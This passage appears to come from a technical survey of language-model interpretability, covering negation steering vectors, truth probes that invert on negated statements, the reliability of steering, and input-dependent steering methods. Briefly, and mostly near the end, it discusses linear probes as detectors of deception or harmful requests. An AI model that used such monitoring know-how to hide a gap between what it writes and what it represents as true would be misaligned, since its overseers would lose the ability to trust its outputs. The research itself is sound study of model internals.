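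Adding the vector to an affirmative sentence usually made its translation negative, and subtracting it from a negated one usually made the translation affirmative. A case counted as a success only if the translation was also in the right language, wasn't garbled and kept the rest of the content. The table gives the success rate for adding the vector, followed by the rate for subtracting it, to the nearest percent, by the language of the original sentence.

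| Model | English | Vietnamese | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 87 / 77 | 65 / 82 | 82 / 99 | 85 / 96 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 98 / 88 | 83 / 96 | 92 / 94 | 99 / 98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99 / 95 | 93 / 97 | 84 / 100 | 98 / 97 |
| Qwen3 4B | 91 / 93 | 78 / 96 | 60 / 98 | 97 / 96 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 98 / 93 | 97 / 94 | 95 / 98 | 99 / 95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 / 91 | 86 / 75 | 87 / 95 | 95 / 96 |

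Random vectors typically succeeded 0% of the time. A vector from one language also worked on the others, with average success rates of 80% to 95% across the six models. However, the French vector removed only 43% of English negations in Llama. Cosines between the vectors for different languages ranged from 0.48 to 0.82. In three of the models, the English vector worked at least 85% of the time on Russian, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, none of which were used to build it. The vectors also worked well on longer, more natural sentences, except when inserting negations in Llama, where they succeeded 58% to 86% of the time.

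The vector affects more than the word "not". In 44 cases, a model had translated a Chinese negation with a word such as "unwilling" or "rarely". Subtracting the vector reversed the meaning in 68% of these cases, for example by turning "unwilling" into "want".

A single feature from a sparse autoencoder could also do this. In Gemma 3 4B, one feature responds strongly to negation words in all four languages, and steering with it succeeded at least 91% of the time in each direction. The feature seems to mark the presence of negation, which is a property of the sentence rather than an operation on it.

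Nguyen and colleagues got these success rates by adding or subtracting the vector depending on whether the sentence was affirmative or negated. Adding it to an already negated sentence would move that sentence further from the affirmative side, so adding the same vector can't negate both kinds of sentence. As with opposites, that would take a reflection, and they tested only addition and subtraction.

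Their results show only that adding the average difference makes later layers produce or omit a negation, which is the trigger claim. They don't show that this difference is the offset between an affirmative sentence and its negation, because the researchers measured it at one token but added 2, 4 or 6 times that vector to every token of the sentence.

### Building a representation of "not Y"

Translating "not" into another language doesn't require working out what it implies. Completing "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" is harder because the model has to find something that fits. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, tested six open models on 648 prompts like this one, each paired with the same prompt without the "not". For each pair, they chose two candidate answers, such as "frog" and "mammal", and checked which one the model scored higher.

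The models preferred the right answer on 92% to 97% of the positive prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. Even so, inserting "not" moved the scores towards the right answer in 95% to 98% of pairs. For example, a model might assign "frog" ten times the probability of "mammal" without the "not" and twice the probability with it, which still leaves the wrong answer ahead.

To produce this effect, "not" has to change the final activation in a way that depends on the word it applies to. If it added the same vector every time, it would add the same amount to each candidate word's score every time, as with opposites. But "not" has to favour "mammal" over "frog" in "not an amphibian" and do the reverse in "not a mammal".

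Zhou and colleagues traced how this happens, mostly in Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers:

1. Attention heads in early layers copy information about "not" to the last token of the negated phrase. By layer 4, a linear classifier can tell almost perfectly whether the phrase is negated.
2. Attention heads around layer 14 carry a combined representation of "not Y" to the end of the prompt. Disabling them causes a sharp drop in accuracy.
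3. Feed-forward networks in later layers raise the scores of words that fit. After "not gases at room temperature", for example, one feature promotes "metal" and "silver".

The evidence for the combined representation comes from decoding the attention output as if it were a final activation and taking the highest-scoring words. For "not gas" these included "solid", and for "not located near the ocean" they included "inland". In over 80% of prompts, another language model judged that at least one of the top ten words in some layer from 10 to 18 was related to "not Y". This test is lenient, since any one of up to 90 words could satisfy it. But the matches were most common at layer 14, where disabling attention also did the most damage.

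The same heads also lower the scores of words related to Y, such as "European" when Y is "Europe", though Zhou and colleagues found this in only about 30% of prompts. They conclude that the models mainly build a representation of what "not Y" includes and, to a lesser extent, suppress Y.

"Not Y" may start out as the sum of a vector for "not" and a vector for Y. At the last token of Y in layer 11, activations with and without "not" differ along roughly one direction, and Zhou and colleagues consider it plausible that the activation there is such a sum. Later layers then compute something from the two vectors that isn't a sum. The toy model of opposites worked this way, storing a word and a task side by side until a later layer multiplied them. The vector that Nguyen and colleagues add in early and middle layers may be this vector for "not", though the two groups studied different tasks.

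The wrong answers come largely from attention heads in the second half of the network, which promote words associated with Y regardless of whether "not" comes before it. When Zhou and colleagues disabled attention at the end of the prompt from a certain layer onwards, accuracy on the negated prompts rose to between 64% and 69%. These figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best layer for each model.

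### Below chance on negated facts

If models often fail to apply "not" in what they write, a probe that reads truth from their activations might fail too. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, tested this on LLaMA 30B. They rebuilt an existing kind of truth probe, a small neural network trained on activations for statements labelled true or false, nearly all of them affirmative.

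The probes were right 81–83% of the time on scientific facts they hadn't seen in training, but only 37–41% of the time on negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true, so guessing would have done better. On statements about companies, negation lowered accuracy from 72–77% to 43–56%.

Levinstein and Herrmann suggest that such a probe may have learned a property that coincides with truth in its training data, such as "true and contains no negation". But a probe that detected exactly this property would classify every negated sentence as false and be right about half the time. The probes scored lower than that on scientific facts, which suggests that they partly reversed true and false.

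### A model of truth and polarity

A simple model accounts both for this reversal and for the fact that a negation vector needs a different sign for different inputs. Let t be 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let p be 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. Ignoring the topic and everything else, suppose the activation is

ta + tpb + pd

where a, b and d are vectors at right angles to each other. The vector a represents truth in general, and d marks polarity. The product tp is less familiar, but it has a simple meaning. It is 1 if the sentence would be true without its "not", so "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both have tp = 1.

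| Sentence | t | p | tp | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 | 1 | a + b + d |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | 1 | −1 | −a − b + d |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 | −1 | a − b − d |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | 1 | −a + b − d |

Inserting "not" into "Paris is in France" changes the activation by −2a − 2d. Inserting it into "Paris is in Japan" changes the activation by 2a − 2d. Averaging over equal numbers of true and false sentences cancels the changes in truth and leaves only the polarity marker, −2d. Many of Nguyen and colleagues' sentences, such as "We will finish the chapter tonight", have no truth value that a model could know, so any truth component would probably average out too.

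Removing "not" adds 2d on average, and the changes over all four sentences sum to zero, as they must when negating twice returns the original sentence. A matrix can negate every sentence by flipping the signs of the parts along a and d and leaving the part along b unchanged, which a constant offset can't do.

Now suppose we train a probe on affirmative sentences only. The true ones are at a + b + d and the false ones at −a − b + d, so they differ by 2(a + b). If the noise is equal in every direction, the best weights are proportional to a + b. For an affirmative sentence, the score is

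(a + b) · (ta + tb + d) = t(|a|² + |b|²)

which always has the right sign. For a negated sentence, the score is

(a + b) · (ta − tb − d) = t(|a|² − |b|²)

If a has length 2 and b has length 1, the score is 3t, and the probe still works. If a has length 1 and b has length 2, the score is −3t, and the probe mislabels every negated sentence. If the lengths are equal, the score is always zero.

The best probe for negated sentences alone has weights a − b. Averaging it with the affirmative probe, a + b, gives a, which separates true from false sentences of both kinds, however long b is. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences therefore fixes the problem.

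The model is adapted from *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024), which showed that in several Llama and Gemma models, true and false statements separate along one direction when they are affirmative and along another when they are negated. The paper's version has no d because it gives each set of sentences, such as statements about cities or negated statements about cities, its own average and describes only the departures from that average. According to a summary of the paper, a classifier built on this idea distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy.

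*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how to train that classifier. The method fits one direction to the truth labels and another to the polarity labels, projects each activation onto both, and combines the two numbers into a single score. The second direction corresponds to d in the model above. Some later papers instead call b the "polarity direction", which is easy to misread because you can't tell from b alone whether a sentence is negated.

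### Which component is larger?

Under the model, a probe trained on affirmative sentences should invert wherever b is longer than a. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on facts each written in four forms (affirmative or negated, true or false). It measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. Chance is 0.5, and 0 means that every true sentence scores below every false one.

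A direction from the affirmative sentences had an AUC of 0.981 on other affirmative sentences and 0.079 on negated ones. The general direction, which combined both polarities, had 0.954 on the negated ones. The cosine between the truth directions for the two polarities was −0.415. In the model above, this cosine is

(|a|² − |b|²) / (|a|² + |b|²)

so b would be about 1.6 times as long as a, and the probe should invert, as it did.

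Another of Vicidomini's results is consistent with this. The differences between true and false sentences are 2(a + b) for affirmative pairs and 2(a − b) for negated pairs, so a mixture of both varies most along whichever of a and b is longer. The main direction of such a mixture, computed without the polarity labels, had a cosine of 0.959 with b and only 0.157 with a.

The balance between a and b changes from layer to layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026) trained probes on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on new sentences of the same kind, but those from layers 4 to 10 had an AUC close to 0 on negated sentences. Probes from the middle layers worked well on both kinds of sentence.

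Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variation related to truth lies along each direction. At layer 7, about 38% lay along b and 10% along a. At layer 12, each direction accounted for about 33%, and in the middle layers a's share became the larger as b's shrank. The sign of |a|² − |b|² therefore changes at about the depth where the probes stop inverting. Bürger and colleagues had studied layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues argue that the two-dimensional pattern reflects a transition within the network rather than a universal property of truth directions.

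The almost perfect inversion in the early layers means that these layers already represent whether Paris is in France but have not yet applied the "not". The explanation they give is that the first layers capture polarity and have not yet computed truth, but a probe that had picked up only polarity would have an AUC of 0.5, not 0. The later application of "not" matches the order that Zhou and colleagues found, in which information about "not" reaches the negated phrase early and combines with it in the middle layers.

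In larger and newer models, *a* seems to be longer relative to *b*, at least at the layers researchers choose. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted an AUC above 0.5 as a success.

| Model | Topics on which the probes transferred |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
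| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 6 of 6 |

An AUC threshold of 0.5 is generous, since an AUC of 0.51 has little practical use, but it corresponds to whether a is longer than b. Bao and colleagues used layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B and layer 13 of its instruction-tuned version. Both are close to the layer where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong, so the mixed result may be due as much to the layer as to the model.

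Training on both polarities works well in a larger model. *Social Priors* (2026) reports a general truth direction in Qwen3-32B with an AUC of 1.0 on both affirmative and negated statements. The training data were statements about cities and Spanish–English translations, and their negations. On other statements, the same direction had an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 in 15 models, even after fine-tuning. But with the threshold set so that only 1% of false statements were classified as true, only half of the true statements were classified correctly in the typical model.

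### Is the probe or the model at fault?

Bao and colleagues dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's conclusion that the probing methods cause the failure. In the more capable models, all four of their probe designs, from a simple difference of averages to a neural network, performed about equally well. Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency is in the language model, and that a simple probe will find a consistent truth direction if the model has one. Their probes also did little better than chance on a Llama model with random weights, so the probes weren't creating the direction.

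In the truth and polarity model, both sides are partly right. Whether a is longer than b depends on the language model. But affirmative sentences contain a and b only as the sum a + b, so no probe trained only on those sentences can separate them. A failed transfer also doesn't show that a model lacks a general truth direction. Vicidomini's two directions came from the same activations, but their AUCs on negated sentences were 0.079 and 0.954.

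Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements about companies to the training data, but their probes' accuracy on negated facts was still only 53% to 60%. However, the training data had only 550 negated sentences to about 16,000 affirmative ones. If a probe's weights are the average difference between true and false sentences, this mixture gives roughly a + 0.93b, which still inverts the probe's answers on negated sentences if b is slightly longer than a. This calculation is only a guide, because their probes were neural networks. The probes also read activations at the last word of each sentence instead of the full stop, and Vicidomini found that this mixes the identity of the word with the model's judgement of the sentence.

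The choice of layers doesn't explain the failure, though. LLaMA 30B has 60 layers, and Levinstein and Herrmann probed layers 52, 56 and 60. We would expect a to dominate that late if the model resembled Llama 3.1 8B. Either LLaMA 30B never developed a strong general direction or its truth directions varied too much between topics.

They also tested probes trained without truth labels. The method, contrast-consistent search, uses pairs made of a sentence and its negation. It trains a probe to give the two sentences outputs that are far apart and add up to 1, because if one sentence is true, the other must be false. But negating a sentence changes the sign of p as well as t, so a probe that reads polarity meets the condition as well as one that reads truth. At two of the three layers, the probes read polarity. Their outputs averaged 0.97 or more for affirmative sentences and less than 0.04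 for negated ones, and their accuracy on truth was close to chance.

The method subtracts each group's average from its activations to prevent this problem. Levinstein and Herrmann did this, but their probes still detected negation. The truth and polarity model suggests why. Subtracting the averages removes d and leaves t(a + b) for affirmative sentences and t(a − b) for negated ones. The parts along a and b have the same sign in every affirmative sentence and opposite signs in every negated one. A linear probe can't use this difference to detect negation, but a neural network can, and the probes behind these figures were networks with 100 hidden units.

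Even when the polarities are balanced, a probe might learn a property other than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann's examples include "true and commonly believed" and "true and easily verified online". The algebra is the same for any property that stays constant in the training data. If every sentence is in English, a probe can't separate truth from the product of truth and "is in English", and it may invert its labels on French sentences. In a discussion of *Truth is Universal*, Bürger accepts that the general direction could be a combination of such features. He notes that it transferred to new topics, new types of statement and more realistic conversations, but agrees that it needs many more tests.

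Some later tests did find limits. Poulis and colleagues compared statements on their own with the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions in the two settings were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers. The directions also transferred poorly to statements that require counting. On claims about how many of five cities are in a country, a probe trained on two-city claims had an AUC of 0.57, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on five-city claims. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) found that placing affirmed or negated premises before a statement shifted its position along the truth direction, but so did adding irrelevant information.

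### Reading a mismatch

A sentence is true if its polarity matches the underlying fact. "Paris is not in Japan" is true because the sentence is negated and Paris isn't in Japan. In the notation above, t is the product of p and tp, and a linear probe cannot compute a product.

To see why, suppose a model represents only the underlying fact and the polarity, so that the activation is tpb + pd. With b and d of length 1, the two kinds of true sentence are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the two kinds of false sentence are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). A probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold term c would have to satisfy

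w₁ + w₂ + c > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + c > 0

for the true sentences. Adding these gives c > 0. For the false sentences it would have to satisfy

w₁ − w₂ + c < 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + c < 0

which gives c < 0. No linear probe can do both, although one probe can read the fact perfectly and another can read the polarity. Truth becomes readable only if the model computes the match and gives it a direction of its own, which is the vector a. The same holds for any other mismatch between two properties, including deception if it consists of a gap between what a model writes and what it represents as true.

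A neural network used as a probe can compute the product itself, so it may detect a mismatch that the language model never computed. This makes the probe's success harder to interpret.

Computing whether a statement is true can help a model predict text. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer transformer on text in which true statements tended to appear together, as did false ones. Telling the two apart improved the model's predictions, and it developed a linear representation of truth.

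In *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026) looked for a match between the polarities (affirmative or negative) of two sentences. Their prompts gave an assumption, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA", and asked whether the claim was true, false or impossible to determine. If the sentences describe the same event, the claim is true when their polarities agree and false when they differ. If the sentences describe different events, the answer is impossible to determine.

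Only three of seven models could do the task reliably, and Doan and colleagues studied two of them, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. For each property, they searched for 64 directions in activation space that control it. They replaced the part of the activation along those directions with the corresponding part from another prompt and checked whether the answer changed as it should. The table shows how often it did, taking the worst result across several control conditions.

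| Property | Qwen3-8B, end of claim | Qwen3-8B, answer | Phi-4 Mini, end of claim | Phi-4 Mini, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polarity of the claim | 88.1% | 13.3% | 77.0% | 52.4% |
| Whether the polarities agree | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.8% | 99.4% |

By the time the models answer, whether the two polarities agree is much easier to control than the polarity of the claim. The directions also work without the word "not". Doan and colleagues found them using "did not", and the directions worked at least 98% of the time on other forms of negation, including "failed to".

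This is good evidence that a mismatch can have its own representation once a model has computed it. But when the events match, the answer is true exactly when the polarities agree, so Doan and colleagues can't tell whether they found a representation of agreement or of truth. They also copied the agreement part from prompts about different events into prompts about the same event. The answer should have stayed the same when the polarities agreed in both prompts or differed in both, but it did so at most 13.5% of the time. The models may compute agreement only for matching events, or represent it differently when the events don't match.

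## When does a single steering vector work across inputs?

A steering vector adds the same numbers to every activation, so it can work as an offset only if the wanted change is roughly the same across inputs. For example, a vector for "not" negates a sentence's translation only if the sentence is affirmative. Other steering vectors have similar limits on which inputs they work for.

Suppose we want a model to write more formally, and we have three casual replies, each with a formal version. The table shows one case where the differences from casual to formal agree and another where they mostly cancel.

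| | Differences agree | Differences cancel |
|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | (4, 3) | (3, 4) |
| Pair 2 | (4, −3) | (3, −4) |
| Pair 3 | (5, 0) | (−5, 0) |
| Average, used as the steering vector | (4.33, 0) | (0.33, 0) |
| Cosine of each difference with the average | 0.8, 0.8, 1 | 0.6, 0.6, −1 |
| Directional agreement (average cosine) | 0.87 | 0.07 |

All six differences have length 5, so each casual activation starts 5 away from its target. In the first case, adding the steering vector reduces these distances to 3.02, 3.02 and 0.67. In the second case, the distances become 4.81, 4.81 and 5.33. Scaling up the second vector doesn't help. Multiplying it by 15 gives (5, 0), which leaves the first two activations 4.47 from their targets and the third 10 away.

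When the differences all have the same length, their directional agreement is the length of their average divided by that length (4.33/5 = 0.87 and 0.33/5 = 0.07). A steering vector much shorter than the differences it averages is therefore a sign that they point in different directions.

### How often steering pushes the wrong way

Braun and colleagues tested steering on 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. For each dataset, they built a vector at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others. They measured how much steering raised the score of the wanted answer relative to the other answer.

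Steering raised the intended answer's relative score on average, but lowered it on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. It includes questions where the model's preferred answer stayed the same.

Braun and colleagues produced the training activations with seven types of prompt, which used different combinations of an instruction, five worked examples and an answer already filled in. Vectors from the same questions but different prompt types had cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86. No prompt type clearly worked best, and with every type, steering still pushed between 29% and 43% of questions the wrong way.

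Two properties of the training activations did predict which datasets would steer well. One was directional agreement. The other was how well the two groups of activations separate along the line through their averages, which Braun and colleagues measured as

d′ = distance between the averages / typical spread within a group

If the two groups' averages are 6 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 3, and a threshold halfway between the averages misclassifies about 7% of bell-shaped data. If the standard deviation is 6, d′ is 1 and the threshold misclassifies 31%. In datasets with higher agreement or higher d′, steering had larger effects and pushed fewer questions the wrong way.

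Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), extends these results. On the six datasets where steering worked best, the average effect was equivalent to multiplying the odds of the wanted answer by 8 to 23. The vector still made the wanted answer less likely on 9.5% to 22.5% of questions in those datasets, depending on the prompt type. On the six worst datasets, it did so on about half the questions.

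Braun also found that the individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the datasets where steering worked best, and more than four times as long where it worked worst. Lengths varied little within a dataset, so these ratios imply a directional agreement of roughly 0.5 in the best datasets and below 0.25 in the worst.

An agreement of 0.5 means that a typical difference is about 60° from the steering vector. The best constant offset then leaves about three-quarters of the differences' average squared length unexplained. Successful steering is therefore poor evidence that a behaviour is a constant offset, because the vector only has to push activations in a way that later layers turn into the behaviour, which is the trigger claim.

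### No offset, noisy examples or the wrong strength

The impossibility proofs do not rule out a constant offset for an ordinary steering dataset, because every pair in it goes from an answer without the behaviour to an answer with it.

However, part of the difference can point in opposite directions for different inputs. When the behaviour is honesty, the right answer is "Yes" to "Is the sky often blue?" and "No" to "Is grass usually purple?" The difference for the first question includes a step from "No" to "Yes", and the difference for the second includes the reverse. No single vector can make both steps, and they cancel in the average if there are equal numbers of each.

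A steering vector averaged from differences that point in different directions can still work if those differences share a component. Suppose honesty adds 3 to the first number of an activation, and the choice of "Yes" or "No" moves the second number up or down by 4. The differences are then (3, 4) and (3, −4), which average to (3, 0). Each difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.6 with this average, but the average is exactly the honesty component. If the model has no honesty component at the chosen layer, the average is zero, and neither more examples nor a different steering strength will produce a useful offset.

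Agreement can also be high because the prompts share wording. For some prompt types, Braun put an instruction before every question and took the activation before the model answered. A vector built from ten of these pairs usually had a cosine above 0.95 with the one built from 500, but the vectors did not steer better. Agreement was probably high because the instructions were the same in every pair, which made much of the difference between the two activations the same too. Directional agreement is thus more useful for comparing behaviours than for comparing prompts. However, Braun tested every vector on the same plain question format, which may have favoured vectors built from that format.

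Noisy examples are a separate problem that more data can fix. For most datasets, Braun needed about 150 pairs to get a vector whose cosine similarity to the 500-pair vector was above 0.95. The experiments used 250 pairs, so noise in the average was probably not the main cause of failure.

An average steering vector can be estimated precisely even when few inputs resemble it. Suppose each pair's difference has a cosine of 0.25 with the true average, and the deviations are random. A vector averaged from 10 pairs then has an expected cosine of about 0.63 with the true average, and one from 150 pairs about 0.95. More pairs improve the estimate, but the individual differences are still about 75° from the true average.

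How well a steering vector works also depends on its strength. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including personality traits and personas such as a pirate. As they increased the strength from 1 to 20, the behaviour usually became more pronounced and then faded, while the text became steadily less coherent and less relevant. For a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples worked at higher strengths, so when a strength seems too high, part of the problem may be a noisy vector.

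Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between steering success and the size of the gap between the positive and negative examples. This is consistent with Braun and colleagues' findings, because the size of the gap doesn't measure how much the groups overlap or whether the individual differences agree. In the example above, a gap of 6 gave a d′ of 3 or 1, depending on the spread.

Braun concludes that steering is unreliable mainly because the activation differences within a dataset point in different directions. Braun reasons that these differences have similar lengths, so one steering strength should suit most of them. Braun acknowledges that the evidence is correlational and comes from one model.

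The thesis also reports that linear classifiers completely separated the two groups, even in datasets where the groups overlapped along the steering line. But Braun fitted and checked the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations, and in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any 1,000 points, even with random labels. The separation therefore doesn't show that the model represents these behaviours clearly and that steering merely uses the wrong direction.

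### Context moves each word differently

Steering adds the same vector in many contexts, so it matters whether changing the context shifts all concepts in the same way. Hu and colleagues studied this in 23 base models, which have had no chat training. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept: w", and into five others, such as "Thinking of a typical situation involving w". A word's displacement is its activation in one of the other prompts minus its activation in the neutral prompt. Hu and colleagues call the displacements of all the words together a field.

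For four of the models, at three depths each, Hu and colleagues report that the leading direction of a field explained only 7% to 15% of the variation in the displacements' directions. They conclude that no single vector captures the effect of context.

The percentage understates how well a constant offset fits, because it covers only variation around the average displacement and leaves out the shift that all the words share. If every word moved by 10 units in one direction and varied slightly in many others, a constant offset would be nearly right, but the leading direction of variation would explain very little of that variation.

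The angles are more informative. A typical displacement was 38° to 50° from the average direction, whereas unrelated directions are about 90° apart. The corresponding cosines, roughly 0.64 to 0.79, are higher than the agreement of about 0.5 in Braun's best datasets. A constant offset therefore describes a change of context only roughly, but better than it describes most behaviours that people try to steer.

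The remaining variation is systematic. Abstract words deviated more from the average direction than concrete ones (correlations between concreteness and deviation ranged from −0.21 to −0.41). Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less.

The pattern also carries over between models. Hu and colleagues predicted how a new word would move in Llama 3.1 8B by averaging how other words moved there, weighting each word by how similarly it and the new word moved in Qwen2.5-7B. The predictions captured some of each word's departure from the average, while predictions with shuffled weights did not. They did not test steering, but their results suggest that a method could anticipate part of the correction each input needs.

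### A cylinder around each input

Braun takes unreliable steering as a sign that many behaviours are not represented linearly. In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that steering can be unstable even if every concept has a fixed direction.

A space with d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, so a model with more concepts than dimensions must let some of their directions overlap, even when the concepts are independent. Steering towards one concept then also changes the concepts that overlap with it.

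For example, suppose formality has the direction (0.8, 0.6) and politeness has the direction (0.8, −0.6). If changing a particular activation to produce a good formal reply requires adding 5 units of each, the total change is (4, 3) + (4, −3) = (8, 0). Gao and colleagues call the line along this change the axis. The two concepts' components perpendicular to the axis, (0, 3) and (0, −3), cancel.

A steering vector averaged over many inputs will rarely lie exactly on this axis, and two vectors equally close to it can have quite different effects. For example, (8, 2) and (8, −2) both have a cosine of 0.97 with the axis, but the first adds 6.67 units of formality and 3.33 of politeness, while the second adds 3.33 of formality and 6.67 of politeness.

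With more dimensions, a vector can deviate from the axis in many directions. If we keep only the two most important dimensions, these directions form a circle around the axis. Deviation helps the concept we want in some sectors of the circle and its competitors in others. The cylinder is named for this axis and the circles around it.

Gao and colleagues prove that the helpful sectors cannot be located from the difference vector. Suppose brevity has the direction (1, 0). The difference (8, 0) could then also consist of 2.5 units of formality, 2.5 of politeness and 4 of brevity. Different mixtures can give the same difference, so knowing the axis is not enough to predict how an input will respond to steering.

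One test of this account used 100 concepts on Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat. For each input, the steering vector was split into a part along that input's axis and a part perpendicular to it, and the perpendicular part was gradually removed. When more of the perpendicular part remained, the concept appeared at lower steering strengths, but the text also broke down at lower strengths. This fits the account, though removing part of a vector also shortens it, so weaker steering could explain some of both effects.

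Another test compared pairs of inputs steered towards the same concept. Inputs with similar difference vectors did not start to show the concept at similar steering strengths (the correlation was −0.034). The hypothesis predicts this, but so would any other explanation that makes individual responses hard to predict, such as noisy measurements.

If each vector deviates from the axis in its own direction, we would expect each to fail on different inputs. One of Braun's results is also consistent with this. Vectors from different prompt types tended to succeed on the same datasets, with many correlations above 0.8, but often not on the same questions, where some correlations were negative.

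### Letting the change depend on the input

If inputs need different changes, a rule that depends on the input can replace the constant vector. The main types of such rules differ in what they can represent.

| Method | What it can represent | What it cannot represent |
|---|---|---|
| One vector | The same shift everywhere | Swaps, cycles or changes in spread |
| Rotation towards one direction | Different amounts of movement towards the same goal | Different goals for different inputs |
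| Affine map | Shifts that vary with position, including reflections and fixed rotations | Rules that multiply parts of the activation |
| Several vectors | A separate shift for each group of inputs | Different needs within a group |

Adding a fixed steering vector turns a shorter activation more than a longer one pointing in the same direction. For example, adding (0, 5) turns (10, 0) by 27° but turns (5, 0) by 45°. The rotation methods address this because they can turn both activations to the same angle without changing their lengths. Unlike the rotation that takes each weekday to the next, these methods move every activation towards one chosen direction.

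Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, compared rotation with addition in seven models, on tasks such as truthfulness and positive sentiment. They showed that addition can reach the same direction as rotation, and so provide its main benefit, a consistent angle, if the strength is tuned for each token. In the example, adding (0, 10) to the longer activation and (0, 5) to the shorter one brings both to 45°. Addition also lengthens the activations, which is useful at high strength, where keeping the original length made the models much worse at predicting ordinary text. Lengthening the rotated activations by 20% reduced the models' perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of about 1.8, with little effect on the steered behaviour.

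Affine maps can correct for differences in spread. As *Representation Surgery* (2024) points out, a constant shift can match the averages of two groups but leaves their spread unchanged. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, describe when this matters. If both groups are bell-shaped with the same spread, a constant shift turns one into the other with the least total movement. Otherwise the best map is affine, and in one dimension it is

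new x = m₂ + (σ₂/σ₁)(x − m₁)

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages and σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations. If casual replies are at 0, 2 and 4 and formal ones at 9, 10 and 11, the best shift gives 8, 10 and 12. The affine map halves the spread and gives 9, 10 and 11.

However, this map matches groups rather than pairs. If the examples included both hot → cold and cold → hot, the two groups would contain the same points, and the map would leave every word where it is. An affine map can swap opposites only if researchers fit it to individual pairs. Two other methods, AcT and LinEAS, are even more restricted. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes them as fitting a separate map to each number in the activation, so they cannot combine two numbers, which rotating the weekdays would require.

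Using several vectors makes it possible to send hot to cold with one and cold to hot with another, as long as something first determines which word is present. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, select vectors in four steps:

1. Divide the activations for truthful answers into two to six clusters, and do the same for untruthful answers.
2. Pair each untruthful cluster with a truthful one so that the arrows between them are as parallel as possible.
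3. For each new activation, choose the arrow that best fits it, either by direction or by the nearest cluster.
4. Add that arrow to the activation.

They do this separately for selected attention heads. The test was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise score well by answering "I have no comment". The table gives the average gain over no steering. The last column, calculated from their results, leaves out the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B.

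| Method | Six models | Without Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| One vector at one layer | 11% | 12% |
| One vector for each selected head | 16% | 6% |
| Linear map (SEA) | 17% | 21% |
| Several vectors, chosen by direction | 34% | 20% |

Using several steering vectors worked best overall, but much of the lead came from Gemma 2 2B, where it doubled a very low score. On the other five models, a single linear map did about as well. Both methods beat a single vector, which supports the idea that different inputs need different changes.

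The advantage of using several vectors was smaller when Wang and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B towards motives such as reducing inequality in a game where it divided money between itself and a stranger. One vector for each selected head raised the average score by 269%. Several vectors raised it by 262% or 292%, depending on how the method chose between them.

*Where to Steer* (2026) proposes letting the choice of layer depend on the input too. But a more flexible method can also fit noise more easily. TruthfulQA scores fell in all six models when Wang and colleagues let each activation freely combine its nearest truthful and untruthful clusters instead of using the fixed pairs.

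## Can one linear probe detect deception or harm?

One linear probe can detect both fraud and malware requests even if the two change a model's activations in unrelated directions, because it only needs a flat boundary with all the harmful requests on one side and the harmless ones on the other. A steering vector, by contrast, needs the differences between examples to point in roughly the same direction.

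Suppose harmless requests are at (0, 0), requests about fraud at (2, 0) and requests about malware at (0, 2). The offsets from harmless requests to the two harmful kinds are at right angles, so no constant offset fits both. But a linear probe with weights (1, 1) gives scores of 0, 2 and 2, so a threshold of 1 separates both harmful kinds from the harmless requests.

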